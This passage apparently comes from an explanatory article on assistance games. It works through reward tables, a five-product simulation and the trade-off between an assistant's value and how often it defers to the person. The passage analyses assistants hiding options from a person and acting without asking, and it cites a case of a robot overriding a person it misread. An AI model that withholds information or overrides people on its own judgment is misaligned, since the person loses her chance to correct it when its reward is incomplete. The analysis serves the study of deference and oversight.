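| What she reads | What she thinks is at stake | Chance of a mistake | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 7 | 0.1% | 6.99 |
| Manual | 1 | 27% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 1.8% | 3.93 |

The two manual cases average 3.86, so the summary is slightly better. The manual makes her careless when little is at stake, and the loss from this is larger than the gain from her extra care when a lot is at stake.

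The motive can disappear as people become less reliable. In this example, the summary is better only when $\beta$ is above about 0.77. At $\beta = 0.5$, the manual is worth 3.71 and the summary 3.52, because she makes many mistakes even when 7 is at stake, and knowing the stakes helps her avoid them. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any single decision, extra information doesn't hurt if $\beta$ is small enough.

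They motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include length. The result comes entirely from the logistic rule. If her chance of making a mistake didn't depend on the stakes, the manual and the summary would be worth exactly the same. A designer should therefore find out how a user's mistakes depend on the stakes before hiding information for this reason.

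### An experiment with five products

Emmons and colleagues combined these motives in a simulation. A person chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. She sees only the first quality of each product, while the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant can't send messages, but it hides a fixed number of products, starting with those it expects to have the lowest second quality. She then chooses among the rest using the logistic rule. Hiding a product gives her information about its second quality but prevents her from using what she knows about the first.

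They ran 30,000 simulated trials. For a person who makes no mistakes, the averages can also be calculated exactly:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees no second qualities | Assistant sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Hiding products can only do harm if the assistant knows nothing, but an assistant that sees everything should hide two or three. If it could instead tell the person all the second qualities, the average would be 1.48, so hiding products achieves a little over half of what full communication would.

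In another set of trials, the assistant saw two of the second qualities and the person's reliability varied. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which in effect made the choice for her and raised the average from 1.00 to about 1.21. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products wasted more of what she knew.

The experiment had no human participants, and the simulated person never wondered why products were missing or looked for them elsewhere. The results show how the trade-off works in this game, but a designer can't use them to decide how many products to hide from real customers.

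### Value and deference

A code's deference, meaning how often the assistant leaves the decision to the person, is a separate matter from its value. The theorem about larger message systems concerns only value. A similar theorem says that better observations for either player never lower the value of the best code, but it does not say how often the assistant will defer. The table shows how the two quantities change in examples from Garber and colleagues, including the corrected restaurant game:

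| Change | Value of the best code | How often the assistant defers |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the full version number | 1 → 1.33 | 100% → 50% |
| The assistant can no longer tell "some" bugs from "many" | 1.83 → 1.67 | 67% → 33% |
| The kitchen assistant gets a second message | 7.5 → 9.88 | 100% → 20% |
| The kitchen assistant gets a third message | 9.88 → 10.38 | 20% → 100% |
| The person loses her only bit | 1.3 → 1 | 40% → 20% |

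The second row comes from a game in which an assistant offers to fix a programmer's bugs. A novice always benefits, but an expert benefits only if there are many bugs. An assistant that can count the bugs asks first unless there are many. One that can only tell whether there are few asks when there are few and otherwise goes ahead. Restricting what an assistant knows can therefore make it ask less. The last row shows that restricting what the person can say may have the same effect.

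Garber and colleagues chose these games to show what is possible but leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Emmons and colleagues' results are also about value. When the assistant in their examples hides something, it does so to increase the shared reward. They don't measure how often the assistant accepts correction.

Garber and colleagues argue that a reward function may fail to capture everything a person cares about. When it fails, deference protects her in a way that the calculated value doesn't reflect. If the reward in the model were exactly what she wants, only value would matter, and she would have no reason to prefer an assistant that asks more often. When the reward is incomplete, the assistant can follow the best code perfectly and still do harm, because the designer worked out the code from the wrong payoffs. This differs from the failure that Lazarski and Fisac found,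 where a literal robot overrode a person because it had misread her.

Suppose the rice in the restaurant contains shellfish stock. The host knows this, but the designer didn't, so the entry for serving rice to a guest with a prawn allergy should have been −20 instead of −1. With two messages, the code that was best under the designer's payoffs serves the rice without asking, and its true value is only 5.13, less than the 7.5 the players would get with no messages. The code in which the assistant always asks, with one message shared by rice and prawn curry, is still worth 9.75, because the host refuses the rice. Under the designer's payoffs, this code was worth only 0.125 less than the best one.
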